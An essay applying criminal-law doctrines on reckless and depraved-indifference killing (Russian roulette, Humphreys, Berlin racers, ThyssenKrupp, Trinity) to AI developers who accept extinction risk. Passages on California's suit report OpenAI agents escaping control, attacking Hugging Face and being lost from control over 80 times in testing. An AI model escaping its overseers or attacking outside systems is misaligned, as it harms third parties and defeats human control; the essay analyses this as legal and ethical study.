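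In *Humphreys v The State*, Brand (2013) replaced the murder convictions with convictions for culpable homicide and reduced the sentence from twenty years to eight. He agreed that Humphreys must have foreseen that a collision could kill the children. But the collision could also have killed Humphreys, so if Humphreys had accepted their deaths, he must have accepted his own. No evidence suggested that he valued his life less than other people value theirs, so Brand concluded that Humphreys had thought the collision would not happen.

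The inference is sound, because the train threatened everyone in the minibus, but it is only about what Humphreys expected, not how much he cared about his passengers. A driver who cared only about himself would also have crossed only if he was sure he could beat the train, because his own life was at risk.

Sharing a danger is weak evidence of concern for others. By Bostrom's simple formula, a completely selfish developer with 40 years left to live would accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction if success were worth about four and a half extra years to him. He would take this risk without counting the eight billion other people, even though he is fully exposed to it himself.

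Suppose a developer gives each other person's life a millionth of the weight he gives his own. Their lives together then count for 8,000 of his. If he takes a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, himself included, and only he stands to benefit, success would have to be worth almost 900 times his own life for the gamble to make sense to him. So a developer who takes that risk for purely personal rewards, such as money or fame, is close to perfectly indifferent to others, even though he would die with them. But if he believes that everyone will gain as he does, he may be treating others just as he treats himself, and the objection is then that he should have asked them first.

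At most, the children in the minibus would have reached school a few minutes sooner, which was not remotely worth the danger.

### Confidence from earlier escapes

Brand's second reason for thinking Humphreys expected to get across was testimony from two passengers that he had done the same thing twice before without an accident. The boom came down about a minute before a train arrived, so there was usually plenty of time. Those earlier crossings had probably given Humphreys misplaced confidence.

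Humphreys had gambled with children's lives twice before, and this helped to save him from a murder conviction. That is uncomfortable, as the lawyer Chris Shone (2013) suggested by titling his commentary on the case *Is the best defence re-offence?* In New York, a prosecutor might have used the same two incidents to show that Humphreys never learned. They can be evidence for both sides, because a man who keeps getting away with something may come to care less about other people and also become more certain that nobody will get hurt.

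An AI developer could use this part of the defence by pointing to his record of safe releases. He would have more trouble than Humphreys if he had publicly put the risk at 10 per cent. Humphreys seems to have trusted his own judgment of speed and distance, and there is no sign that he expected to fail one time in ten. A Russian roulette player also expects the gun not to fire, but he knows that skill does not affect the outcome. The developer falls somewhere between them, because he relies on his company's skill but has said how often he thinks it could fail.

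### A crash the driver expects to survive

German judges twice considered the danger to the driver in the case of two men who raced along Berlin's Kurfürstendamm in 2016. At a junction further on, one of them ran a red light and killed a man whose car was crossing on green. The Berlin court sentenced both racers to life imprisonment for jointly murdering him (Safferling 2020, *Mordurteil im „Berliner Raser“-Fall teilweise bestätigt*).

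The Federal Court of Justice, or BGH (2018), overturned those first convictions. It held that if a driver does not intend to hurt anyone or cause a crash, his knowledge that he is endangering himself can suggest that he trusted things to go well. The Berlin judges had assumed that men in such heavy, powerful cars feel as safe as if they were in a tank. The federal judges wanted evidence about these two men because there is no general rule about what such drivers think.

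After a second trial ended in the same verdict, the BGH (2020) upheld the conviction of the driver who had hit the victim's car and overturned the other driver's conviction. This time it held that a driver can accept one danger while trusting that a worse one will not occur. He might be willing to hit the side of a crossing car, expecting his seat belt and airbags to save him, and still trust that he will not hit a bus. His fear of hitting a bus does not show that he was unwilling to accept the death of the person in the car. In December 2022, the BVerfG rejected a constitutional challenge to the conviction in *2 BvR 1404/20*.

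The two countries' decisions are more consistent than the different verdicts suggest. Shared danger helps a defendant when it threatens him about as much as it threatens his victims. Humphreys was in the same minibus as the children and faced the same train, while the racer and his victim had very different chances of surviving their collision.

For AI, the argument from shared danger works only for extinction or something close to it, because a superintelligence that kills everybody would also kill the head of the company that built it. But AI could also cause a disaster that kills thousands of people in another country, and he would probably be unharmed. He might sincerely trust that humanity will survive and still be willing to accept a disaster of that size for the sake of success. The fact that he would die in the worst case isn't evidence of whether he has accepted the lesser one.

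### The man who derails the train

All seven judges in *Feingold* seem to have regarded the suicidal train-wrecker from Smith's opinion as depravedly indifferent, although he faces at least as much danger as his victims. German judges make a similar exception. In a case that the law journal HRRS summarizes, a driver wanted to die in the crash he caused, so the danger to himself was no sign that he had trusted in a good outcome.

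Brand's reasoning explains the exception. Sharing a danger is evidence that a person expects to be safe, but only if he wants to survive. The man on the train does not want to survive, so his presence there doesn't count in his favour.

The drivers in Heidgen's case complicate this, since a head-on crash at 70 miles an hour was likely to kill them too. Judge Robert Smith doubted that Heidgen knew what he was doing, because he thought anyone who knowingly did such a thing would have to be suicidal or suffer from "some grandiose illusion" that all the other cars would get out of his way. The majority found enough evidence that Heidgen did know, and upheld his conviction despite the danger to himself. Taliyah Taylor, one of the other two drivers, had put on her seat belt before driving at more than 80 miles an hour without lights and killing a pedestrian. In the majority's view, she took no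 care for anyone else's safety.

The man on the train is a poor model for most AI developers, because they are not trying to die. Smith's deluded driver is closer to what their critics suspect. A developer like that driver puts himself in danger by racing ahead, but only because he assumes that governments, rivals or his own safety team will step in before it is too late.

Humphreys's defence depends on the developer wanting to live, so a developer who has accepted dying in a catastrophe he is helping to cause cannot use it.

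## Who is responsible when many take part and no one has yet died

On a Sunday in October 1961, Stewart Britch, James Atencio and James Marshall spent the day drinking wine in Britch's room in a Boston rooming house, and in the evening they started talking about Russian roulette. Marshall checked that a revolver held one cartridge, spun the cylinder, put the gun to his own head and pulled the trigger. It did not fire. Atencio did the same and survived, then passed the gun to Britch, who spun the cylinder, fired and died. Although all three had taken the same risk and neither survivor was holding the gun when it went off, a jury convicted both survivors of manslaughter.

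The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the convictions in *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963). The survivors' lawyers had argued that the men played three separate games of "solitaire", so each was responsible only for his own turn. The judges thought the jury could instead find "mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise". Atencio and Marshall may have had no duty to stop Britch from playing, but they had a duty not to join in. They could be guilty even if they had not suggested the game or forced him to take his turn.

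A joint enterprise makes each player answerable for the risk of the whole game. If the revolver had six chambers, each pull carried a one-in-six chance of a death, but the chance that the game would kill one of the three players was 1 − (5/6)³, or 42 per cent. AI companies could likewise divide up a risk, with each calling its own share small.

### Whether a race is a joint enterprise

Atencio and Marshall also relied on two drag-racing cases, one from Pennsylvania and one from Georgia. In each, a driver had crashed and died, and an appeal court had held that his surviving competitor was not guilty of manslaughter. The Massachusetts judges answered that the outcome of a drag race depends a good deal on the drivers' skill, whereas Russian roulette is a matter of luck. AI development is closer to the drag race in this respect, because a careless company is presumably more likely to lose control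 of its system than a careful one, so a company whose rival caused a disaster could blame the rival's incompetence.

But the dead men in those two cases had chosen to race. The judges saw "no difficulty" in holding both drivers responsible when the victim is a third person, including a driver whose car never touched the victim. They cited only civil cases for this, which makes it weaker support for a criminal conviction. Still, most people whom AI companies put at risk resemble a pedestrian beside the road rather than a competing driver.

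The companies' better argument is that they never agreed to race. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is an accomplice to someone else's dangerous conduct only if he intends to promote or facilitate it. A drag racer intends the other driver to race because he needs an opponent. The head of an AI company would usually be glad if his rivals gave up, and Stuart Russell believes that all of them would like to "disarm". Rivals who feel this way are not accomplices, and Atencio's game is a poor model for their conduct.

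Accomplice liability is a much better model for people within one company. The executives who choose a project, the researchers who build it and the investors who pay for it all mean to promote it. An investor with shares in two competing laboratories supports both. None of them would be guilty of a reckless killing just for helping, because under the Code an accomplice must have been reckless about the death himself. An engineer who honestly thought the danger imaginary would not meet that requirement, but one who shared his chief executive's estimate of a 10 per cent risk might.

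Governments mostly resemble someone who watches the game. Russell accuses them of a "dereliction of duty", and he may be right, but the duty is mainly political, and voters rather than juries usually decide whether ministers have neglected it. A government that subsidizes its country's companies and urges them to beat foreign rivals does more than watch, because it is encouraging the race.

The trial judge in Boston told the jurors that a player who quit before the fatal shot would not be guilty. The Code sets a stricter test for an accomplice, who must also undo the effect of his help, warn the police in time, or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime. A researcher who resigns from an AI company cannot take back his work, but if he also warns the public, as Jacob Coxon did, he has a better claim to have withdrawn than a colleague who moves to a rival for more money.

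### If we stopped, others would carry on

Many developers say that it would achieve nothing if they alone stopped. Atencio and Marshall argued similarly that Britch, who died when the gun went off in his hand, would have died whatever they had done on their own turns. The judges rejected this argument because the jury could find that the earlier turns had helped bring about the last one.

Suppose three men push a car over a cliff with someone inside, and any two of them could have done it. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died even without his help. If that excused one of them, it would excuse all three, and nobody would be responsible for the death. Criminal courts avoid this result by holding each man responsible for what he helped to do. For the same reason, a hired killer has no defense if his client had another killer ready to do the job.

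The argument that others would carry on anyway has more force outside court. If a developer's withdrawal would make no difference to the danger, it is hard to say whom he fails to protect by staying, and leaving would sacrifice his job and influence for nothing. But this holds only if the difference is almost exactly zero, and a developer who says that others would carry on has usually shown only that most of the danger would remain. If his company's withdrawal would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.5, the expected number of deaths would fall by 40 million.

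He should also consider why the others would carry on. If they are racing partly because he is, they might slow down if he stopped. The excuse that they would carry on anyway is therefore weakest for the leading company, which the rest are trying to catch, and more honest coming from a company in sixth place.

A more ambitious version, and a belief of the kind Coxon attributed to Anthropic, is that the world is safer with a careful company in the race. This is a justification, since it depends on the company making a large difference for the better. The Code allows a person to choose the lesser of two evils, but he loses this defence to a charge of recklessness if he recklessly helped to create the dilemma or recklessly misjudged the need to act. A company that helped to start the race would therefore have trouble pleading that the race left it no choice.

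A developer who continues only because his rivals do should welcome a rule that would stop everyone, so one way to test the excuse is to see whether he supports one. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive federal bill on AI that Congress has not passed. Their support is some evidence that the excuse is sincere, because the bill would also bind their competitors, but it would be stronger evidence if the bill required all of them to slow down.

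### When the system makes the last move

A developer might also blame the AI system. In the kind of catastrophe that Christiano and Hubinger worry about, nobody at the company would choose to hurt anyone, and the system would make the last decision. When California sued OpenAI over the attack by its agents on Hugging Face, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected in advance the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

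Courts sometimes clear a defendant because another person's free and deliberate act came between his conduct and the death. They can then hold that person responsible instead. If the last actor is a machine, nobody can take the defendant's place, because no court can try a machine. In *Knoller*, the California case about a woman whose dogs killed her neighbour, the dogs acted by themselves and she still faced a murder charge. Even a deliberate human act does not always clear the defendant. Britch was an adult who chose to pull the trigger, and the survivors were still guilty.

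Developers could more plausibly argue that they could not have foreseen what the system did. This may be true of the details, because a system clever enough to defeat its makers would probably do so in a way they had not expected. But a defendant generally needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not each step towards it. An executive who has spent years warning that people might lose control of AI would find it hard to argue that they did not foresee that kind of harm.

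### Managers charged with murder over deaths at work

Film Recovery Systems, a company near Chicago, extracted silver from old X-ray film by soaking it in open vats of cyanide solution. On 10 February 1983 a worker, Stefan Golab, became faint while stirring one of the vats and died of cyanide poisoning. The company had not told its workers that the vats contained cyanide or given them goggles or proper protective clothing, and many of them had suffered headaches, dizziness and vomiting.

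A judge sitting without a jury convicted three managers of murder and sentenced each to 25 years. He also convicted Film Recovery and a sister company of involuntary manslaughter. In Illinois at the time, murder included killing someone by acts that the killer knew created a "strong probability" of death or great bodily harm. This standard was lower than practical certainty but still required knowledge, while involuntary manslaughter required recklessness.

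An Illinois appeal court reversed all the convictions because the verdicts contradicted one another. Under Illinois case law, a single act cannot be both knowing and reckless. A company's state of mind is that of its senior managers, so the trial judge had in effect found that the same three men both knew they would probably kill Golab and were merely reckless about killing him. The appeal judges looked for another manager whose recklessness could explain the companies' guilt, but the best candidate had left before Golab died, and another man who gave orders was only translating them into Spanish. The judges thought the evidence was strong enough for a new trial, and the three managers eventually pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter.

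So the murder convictions failed because the verdicts were inconsistent, not because running a dangerous factory can never be murder. Under the Model Penal Code, the verdicts would have been consistent, since proof of knowledge also counts as proof of recklessness. They would be even easier to reconcile where murder includes extreme-indifference recklessness. Illinois has kept its stricter rule. In *People v. Hale* (2025), the Illinois Appellate Court reversed another murder verdict because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict the defendant of both murder and reckless homicide.

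The facts of Film Recovery are a limited guide to AI, because its managers hid the danger from the people exposed to it, whereas several AI executives have publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology. The reasoning about companies applies more directly. A safety researcher's private belief that a system might kill people would not make an Illinois company guilty, because only the mental states of its directors and senior managers count. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the researcher sent a manager a memo about the danger and the manager ignored it.

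The prosecution over a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin depended on that kind of knowledge. The company was closing the plant and moving its machinery elsewhere. After a fire destroyed another of the group's factories in June 2006, the group made fire prevention a priority and set aside extra money for it. The insurer's engineers recommended an automatic system to detect and put out fires on the Turin line. Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary, postponed the spending until after the move.

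Shortly after midnight on 6 December 2007, a steel strip rubbed against the frame of the machine and set fire to oily paper. The flames burst a hose full of hydraulic oil, and a cloud of burning oil engulfed the workers trying to put the fire out with hand-held extinguishers. Seven of them died. Inspectors later found 116 safety violations at the plant.

As Aimi (2017) recounts in *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp*, a Turin court convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide in 2011 on the basis of dolus eventualis, the acceptance of a foreseen death, and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. The court convicted five other managers, who had failed to press for the safety measures, only of negligent homicide, aggravated because they had foreseen the danger. In 2013 an appeal court reduced Espenhahn's conviction to the same offence and his sentence to ten years.

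The appeal judges thought Espenhahn had hoped his workers' luck would last, and had accepted the risk of small fires but not of a deadly one. They also applied Frank's test, asking whether he would have done the same had he been certain people would die. He would not have, and this is even clearer in his case than in the roulette player's, because he had far more to lose from seven deaths and a criminal trial than to gain from delaying the purchase of fire equipment.

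The prosecutor appealed. He argued that such a test would rule out dolus eventualis in almost any case about safety at work, because no saving is worth a life and every manager could say he would have spent the money if he had been sure someone would die. He also thought Espenhahn's hope had no basis, because the most skilled workers had left and the emergency plan sent those who remained towards the fire.

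Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, agreed with the appeal judges about Espenhahn in *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014). It held that the defendant must have accepted the death itself as a possible consequence of getting what he wanted, not just accepted a dangerous situation. What he would have done had he been certain of the death is only one sign of this. Others include how far he departed from normal precautions, how long he went on, and whether the accident would hurt him too.

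The court had already used the idea that a defendant accepts a possible death to get what he wants. In an earlier case much like Maldonado's, a man in a stolen van fled from the police through red lights at more than 100 kilometres an hour and crashed into another car, and the court objected when appeal judges ruled out intent. The court remarked that dolus eventualis was once applied to people who fired guns at their enemies, and that applying it to lawful activities such as business was new. A judge can easily believe that a thief puts his escape above a stranger's life, but needs more evidence to find that a manager puts his budget above one, partly because so much ordinary management involves small risks to somebody.

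An AI developer in Italy would probably escape the higher charge as Espenhahn did, at least over extinction, because extinction would deprive him of everything he wanted. He might still go to prison. After further appeals, the six ThyssenKrupp managers received sentences ranging from six years and eight months to nine years and eight months. The longest exceeds the eight years Humphreys received in South Africa for the deaths of ten children.

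Espenhahn and his colleagues did succeed with one argument that the harm would have happened anyway. The Corte di Cassazione found that even if they had ordered the automatic system promptly, it would not have been ready until the middle of 2009, more than a year after the fire. Their failure to install it was still a crime, but it had not caused the disaster. An AI company accused of leaving out a safeguard could likewise argue that the safeguard would not have worked in time. If so, the omission did no harm. But a company that argues that somebody else would have built the dangerous system admits that its own system did the harm.

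### Danger without a death

The trial judge also convicted the three Film Recovery managers of "reckless conduct" towards fourteen of Golab's fellow workers, who had breathed cyanide too but survived. Each manager received 25 years for Golab's death and fourteen terms of 364 days for the reckless conduct, all running at the same time.

For now, everyone AI might kill in future is in the same position as those fourteen. The Code's offence of reckless endangerment covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Jurors can presume both recklessness and danger if someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if he believes it is not loaded. A roulette player whose gun doesn't fire is therefore clearly guilty, but only of a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in jail. If a developer were convicted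 on eight billion counts, and the judge let the sentences run concurrently, as the Illinois judge did, the developer would still serve at most one year.

New York's more serious form of reckless endangerment, the charge in *Feingold*, is a felony with a maximum sentence of seven years. It requires depraved indifference, as the murder charge does, so the same precautions would help a developer defend against either charge.

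Either charge would also raise a question of timing. Pulling a trigger creates the danger immediately, but training a model that is too weak to kill anyone may only bring a later danger closer. The words "may place" help the prosecutor somewhat, but they probably don't cover a system that nobody has built. A person who buys a revolver intending to play roulette next year has not endangered anyone yet. The charge would fit much better once a company has a system that might well cause a catastrophe, but by then there might be very little time to bring it.

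A prosecutor might prefer to charge an attempt, since attempted murder is a serious felony even if the victim is unhurt. But in most American states nobody can be guilty of attempting a reckless killing, a difficulty the law professor Michael Cahill examined in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* (2007). To attempt something is to try to do it, and a reckless person is not trying to kill. The Code follows this view and requires, for an attempt, that the person either wanted the death or believed his act would cause it. So an assassin who misses is guilty of attempted murder, while a roulette player whose gun clicks is guilty of endangerment, although both might have been guilty of murder if the shot had killed someone.

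Colorado is an exception. Its Supreme Court has recognized both attempted reckless manslaughter and attempted extreme-indifference murder, on the ground that a person can intend the dangerous act without intending the result. That reasoning fits the roulette player, who means to pull the trigger. But it could also make every drunk driver who gets home safely guilty of attempted manslaughter. A state that wanted to punish the player more severely could avoid this problem by having a graver endangerment offence, as New York does, with a longer sentence for the worst gambles.

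### Luck

If Malone had stopped after two pulls, he would have shown the same disregard for William Long's life, at somewhat lower odds of killing him, but nobody would have sent him to prison for five to ten years. Under Alexander and Ferzan's theory, people should be judged by their choices rather than the results, so such a large difference in punishment is unfair. Once the player pulls the trigger, he has done everything that depends on him, and the position of the cartridge determines whether someone dies.

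The philosopher David Lewis offered a partial defence of the gap in punishment in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He was writing about people who try to kill, but his argument applies just as well to people who gamble with others' lives. Lewis imagined courts that convicted all such people of the same crime and then made them draw straws for the heavy sentence, with the odds of a short straw matching the danger each had created. This would be strange, but equally guilty people would face equal risks of punishment. Lewis suggested that we already run a lottery like this in disguise, in which the draw is whether the victim dies, though he was unsure whether it was just.

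The lottery works fairly well for Russian roulette but fails completely for extinction. If a death brings 20 years in prison and an empty chamber brings one, a player who pulls the trigger once faces an average sentence of 20/6 + 5/6, or about 4.2 years. A developer who takes a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to serve one year for endangerment and no chance of serving longer, so his average sentence is 0.9 years. That average falls as the risk rises, to six months at a 50 per cent risk.

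A penalty that falls equally on the guilty and their victims is not a punishment, so the developer is not punished if the gamble goes wrong and he dies along with eight billion innocent people. In a way, his position is still a perfect form of Lewis's lottery, because he faces exactly the risk that he imposes on everyone else.

Results also matter when nobody knows the odds because they are evidence of how large the risk was. A click in Russian roulette adds no such evidence, since we already know the odds. If developers build superintelligence and it turns out to be harmless, we will have some reason to think that the danger was smaller than the pessimists believed. People would probably judge the developers more kindly, and this would not be wholly irrational. But the harmless result would not clear a developer who believed at the time that the risk was 10 per cent and had no good reason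 for taking it.

### What California accuses OpenAI of

Civil courts can act before anyone dies, and they can order a company to change what it does. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with something the public is entitled to enjoy. It also alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards.

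According to the state, OpenAI knew that its experimental models were dangerous, deliberately removed or left out protections while testing them, and ran the tests in an environment with known flaws. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

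The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed models without adequate safeguards, not that it knowingly killed or injured anyone, though some of the wording sounds like a charge of recklessness. The state does not have to prove a death, a grave risk of one, or any attitude to human life, and it needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. It is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, not the people who run them. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida's earlier suit, filed in June, named Altman personally and accused him of ignoring safety warnings, although that case was about harm to ChatGPT's users.

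OpenAI's spokesman replied that California was singling it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as Barmann reports. The complaint is fair if other companies behaved the same way and California ignored them. As a defence, it has the same weakness as the argument that others would carry on. It also suggests that the danger was common knowledge in the industry, which would help California show that OpenAI should have expected trouble.

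The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. It can leave both possibilities open in a civil case, but a prosecutor trying to prove indifference to life would have to show that OpenAI saw the signs and carried on, because a company that missed them was at most negligent, not reckless. The Iowa Attorney General and a coalition of other states have come closer to the language of endangerment, writing of "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states. They attribute that risk to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, and a jury in a criminal trial would have to be sure whether OpenAI was unable or unwilling.

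## The full test applied to five cases

The five cases are a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger, the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb, and three hypothetical heads of AI companies. All of them might seem to be gambling with other people's lives. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew, how large the risk was, why they took it, what precautions they took and who else was responsible. Usually one of these factors decides the degree of blame, but which factor that is varies from case to case.

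For the three executives, suppose that each releases a system that kills some people but leaves a court to try whoever released it.

### One pull at a stranger

The player has loaded one of six chambers, spun the cylinder and aimed at a stranger's head. He knows the odds, wants a thrill, has taken no precautions and has no accomplices. If the gun fires, he has killed with extreme-indifference recklessness, which is murder in most American states. If it doesn't fire, he is guilty only of reckless endangerment.

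The roulette player's purpose decides the grade of the offense more than the odds do. A rescuer who fires at an attacking lion could run the same one-in-six risk of killing the person he is trying to save and not even be reckless. If the player used a sixty-chamber revolver, the case for a murder conviction would be weaker, but he would still be risking the stranger's life for no good reason.

### The Trinity test

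On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. The project's scientists had considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere but ruled this out before the test, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a post on LessWrong. People still often describe Trinity as a gamble with the whole planet. The post replies to one of them, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI. In a comment on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", he wrote that the scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway, and he feared that a race with China would push AI developers into similar risks.

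The worry dates from 1942, when Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether a bomb could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men decided they needed more experiments to be sure it could not happen.

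Hans Bethe, later the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". He told Horgan this in a 1991 interview, quoted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and added that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. Burning can spread through the air only if fusion supplies energy faster than the air loses it. The most dangerous reaction they considered turns two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and helium. But in very hot air, nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, most of which escape because air is transparent to them. Where they were unsure of the physics, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they hit each other hard enough, and that every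 fusion released the largest possible amount of energy. Even so, in their calculations the air always lost energy faster than it gained it, and at the worst temperature the losses were 1.6 times the gains.

That is a narrow margin when the alternative is the end of the world. But the bomb would have had to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to the worst temperature, billions of degrees, and the LessWrong writer estimates that it was about a hundred million times too weak.

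Even so, the report could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and it called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, although Häggström treats it as a warning that the project had before the test and did not heed. Wellerstein has found a reference to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has not seen that report.

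The closing words are therefore poor evidence of what anyone believed on the morning of the test. But at the time nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in Wiescher and Langanke's view the physicists could not call ignition impossible. Later measurements at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

### Three in a million

The most famous estimate of the risk appeared in 1959, fourteen years after the test, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. According to her account, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

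Bethe rejected the figure in 1976. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, and he thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The science writer Philip Ball wonders in Nautilus how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

However, Teller also remembered a number, saying in an interview for Web of Stories that later measurements and calculations had improved the project's wartime assurance from "one in a million" to something like one in many trillions. Compton may have been more worried than Teller or Bethe, because Bethe said Compton never saw the calculations. People on the project could therefore have held quite different beliefs about the same explosion.

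Bethe was not reckless about ignition, because he saw no risk of it, and he was not negligent, because he had checked and was right. Compton is a harder case if Buck's account is accurate. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means almost 7,000 deaths on average.

A court could not ignore a catastrophic harm just because its probability was tiny. In *People v. Hall* (2000), two lower courts had thrown out a manslaughter charge against a skier who had hit and killed someone, because they found that his skiing was not "likely" to kill anybody. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed and held that courts must weigh the likelihood of a death together with the magnitude of the harm.

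Compton's reason for taking the risk had also become weaker. He and Oppenheimer went ahead in 1942 because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered about ten weeks before Trinity. The war with Japan still gave him a serious reason, and he had at least set a limit and wanted calculations showing the risk was below it. At worst this was ordinary recklessness, and a jury might well have found the risk justified. The grade depends on what he and Bethe each knew. This judgment covers only ignition, not the fallout from the test or the bombing of Japanese cities.

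One might still doubt that anyone could have known the risk was as low as three in a million. If there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contained a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of ignition if it did, the risk from that possibility alone was one in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit. Bomb designers did make serious mistakes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that in 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

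Bethe's best answer was that the margins were large enough to absorb such mistakes. Bethe (1946) pointed out that the air around a bomb reaches roughly a million degrees, while the centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and those elements burn there over millions of years without exploding. This evidence didn't depend on the details of anyone's bomb calculations. He still thought a new check "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb. AI developers have no comparable natural evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

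### Twenty per cent, for market share

Victor runs an AI company and believes its new system has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. He wants to release it before a rival does. To save three months, he cancels the last safety tests and switches off monitoring that his staff told him to keep.

This is extreme-indifference recklessness because of how Victor treats the safeguards. The benefits of superintelligence can justify only the part of the risk that he has to take to get them. That holds even if, as he might argue, the benefits would be enormous, and even though a 20 per cent risk is well within what Bostrom's simplest formula allows.

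Suppose the safeguards would have reduced the risk from 20 per cent to 15. Dropping them would then add 400 million deaths on average. Even if the system would have ended all other deaths on the day of its release, waiting three months would have meant about 15 million more deaths at the present death rate. By this count, Victor's decision to skip the safeguards would save lives only if they cut the risk by less than about 0.2 percentage points. So someone can be extremely optimistic about superintelligence and still condemn what Victor did.

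He could add that his rival would have released something just as dangerous. That might be a reason to keep competing, but it hardly excuses making his own system more dangerous than it had to be. Any engineers who knew his estimate and switched off the monitoring anyway share responsibility, though perhaps at a lower grade if they feared for their jobs.

### Ten per cent, after a costly delay

Nora puts the risk from her company's system at 10 per cent. She has held it back for a year while her staff looked for and fixed faults, and she has lost customers and investors as a result. She thinks the expected benefits to humanity outweigh the expected harm, so she releases it. She has not asked any government or the public for permission.

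The most plausible grade is ordinary recklessness, which makes her guilty of manslaughter, not murder. The delay is strong evidence that she cares about the people she endangers, since she gave up a good deal by waiting. But it doesn't justify the remaining risk, and her case depends on whether anything does.

Nora may be right that the average person alive today would gain, but that would not settle whether she was entitled to take the gamble for everyone else, including people who would have refused it and generations who might never be born. Her 10 per cent is also more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students want companies to make a calculation like Compton's of the chance that an advanced system would escape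 human control. If Nora made one and got 10 per cent, that would be an argument for not releasing the system.

Some people will find this grade too harsh. If the benefits are as large as she thinks and another year of work would achieve nothing, releasing the system may be the best thing she can do, and jurors who were unsure whether the risk was justified would have to acquit her. The case against her is strongest if she could have waited longer or asked for public approval and chose not to. If waiting no longer made the system safer and a legitimate authority had approved the release after hearing her estimate, she would probably not be reckless.

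### One in ten thousand, after ignoring the evidence

Edwin sincerely believes that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. His safety team has sent him test results that point to a much greater danger, and other companies have published similar findings. He has ignored all of it. He releases the system because he thinks it will cure diseases.

He is negligent about the greater danger, and the grade of his offense depends on what he knew. But even his own estimate, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing eight billion people, amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, and he is aware of that risk. If he had released the system as a publicity stunt, taking that risk could be reckless. A jury could more easily accept the risk if he released the system to cure diseases, which would leave only negligence.

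Jurors might also refuse to believe him. The skier in *Hall* was a former racer trained in ski safety, and Stetson University's *People v. Hall Sample Case Brief* mentions this background alongside the finding of sufficient evidence of his "subjective awareness" of the danger. Someone who runs an AI company would face a similar inference about what he knew. And if Edwin left the test results unopened because he suspected what they would show, he was wilfully blind and therefore reckless.

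If Edwin was merely too busy to read the results, the law would grade him as less culpable than Nora, even though she did much more to protect people. That is hard to accept as a ranking of moral blame. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst when they were uncertain, while Edwin did not even look at the evidence against him.

### Building, testing and releasing

A man can load a revolver, test it by firing into a barrel of sand, or fire it at a person. The first two normally endanger nobody. Building an AI system, testing it inside the company and releasing it are similar stages, but it is less clear when the danger begins.

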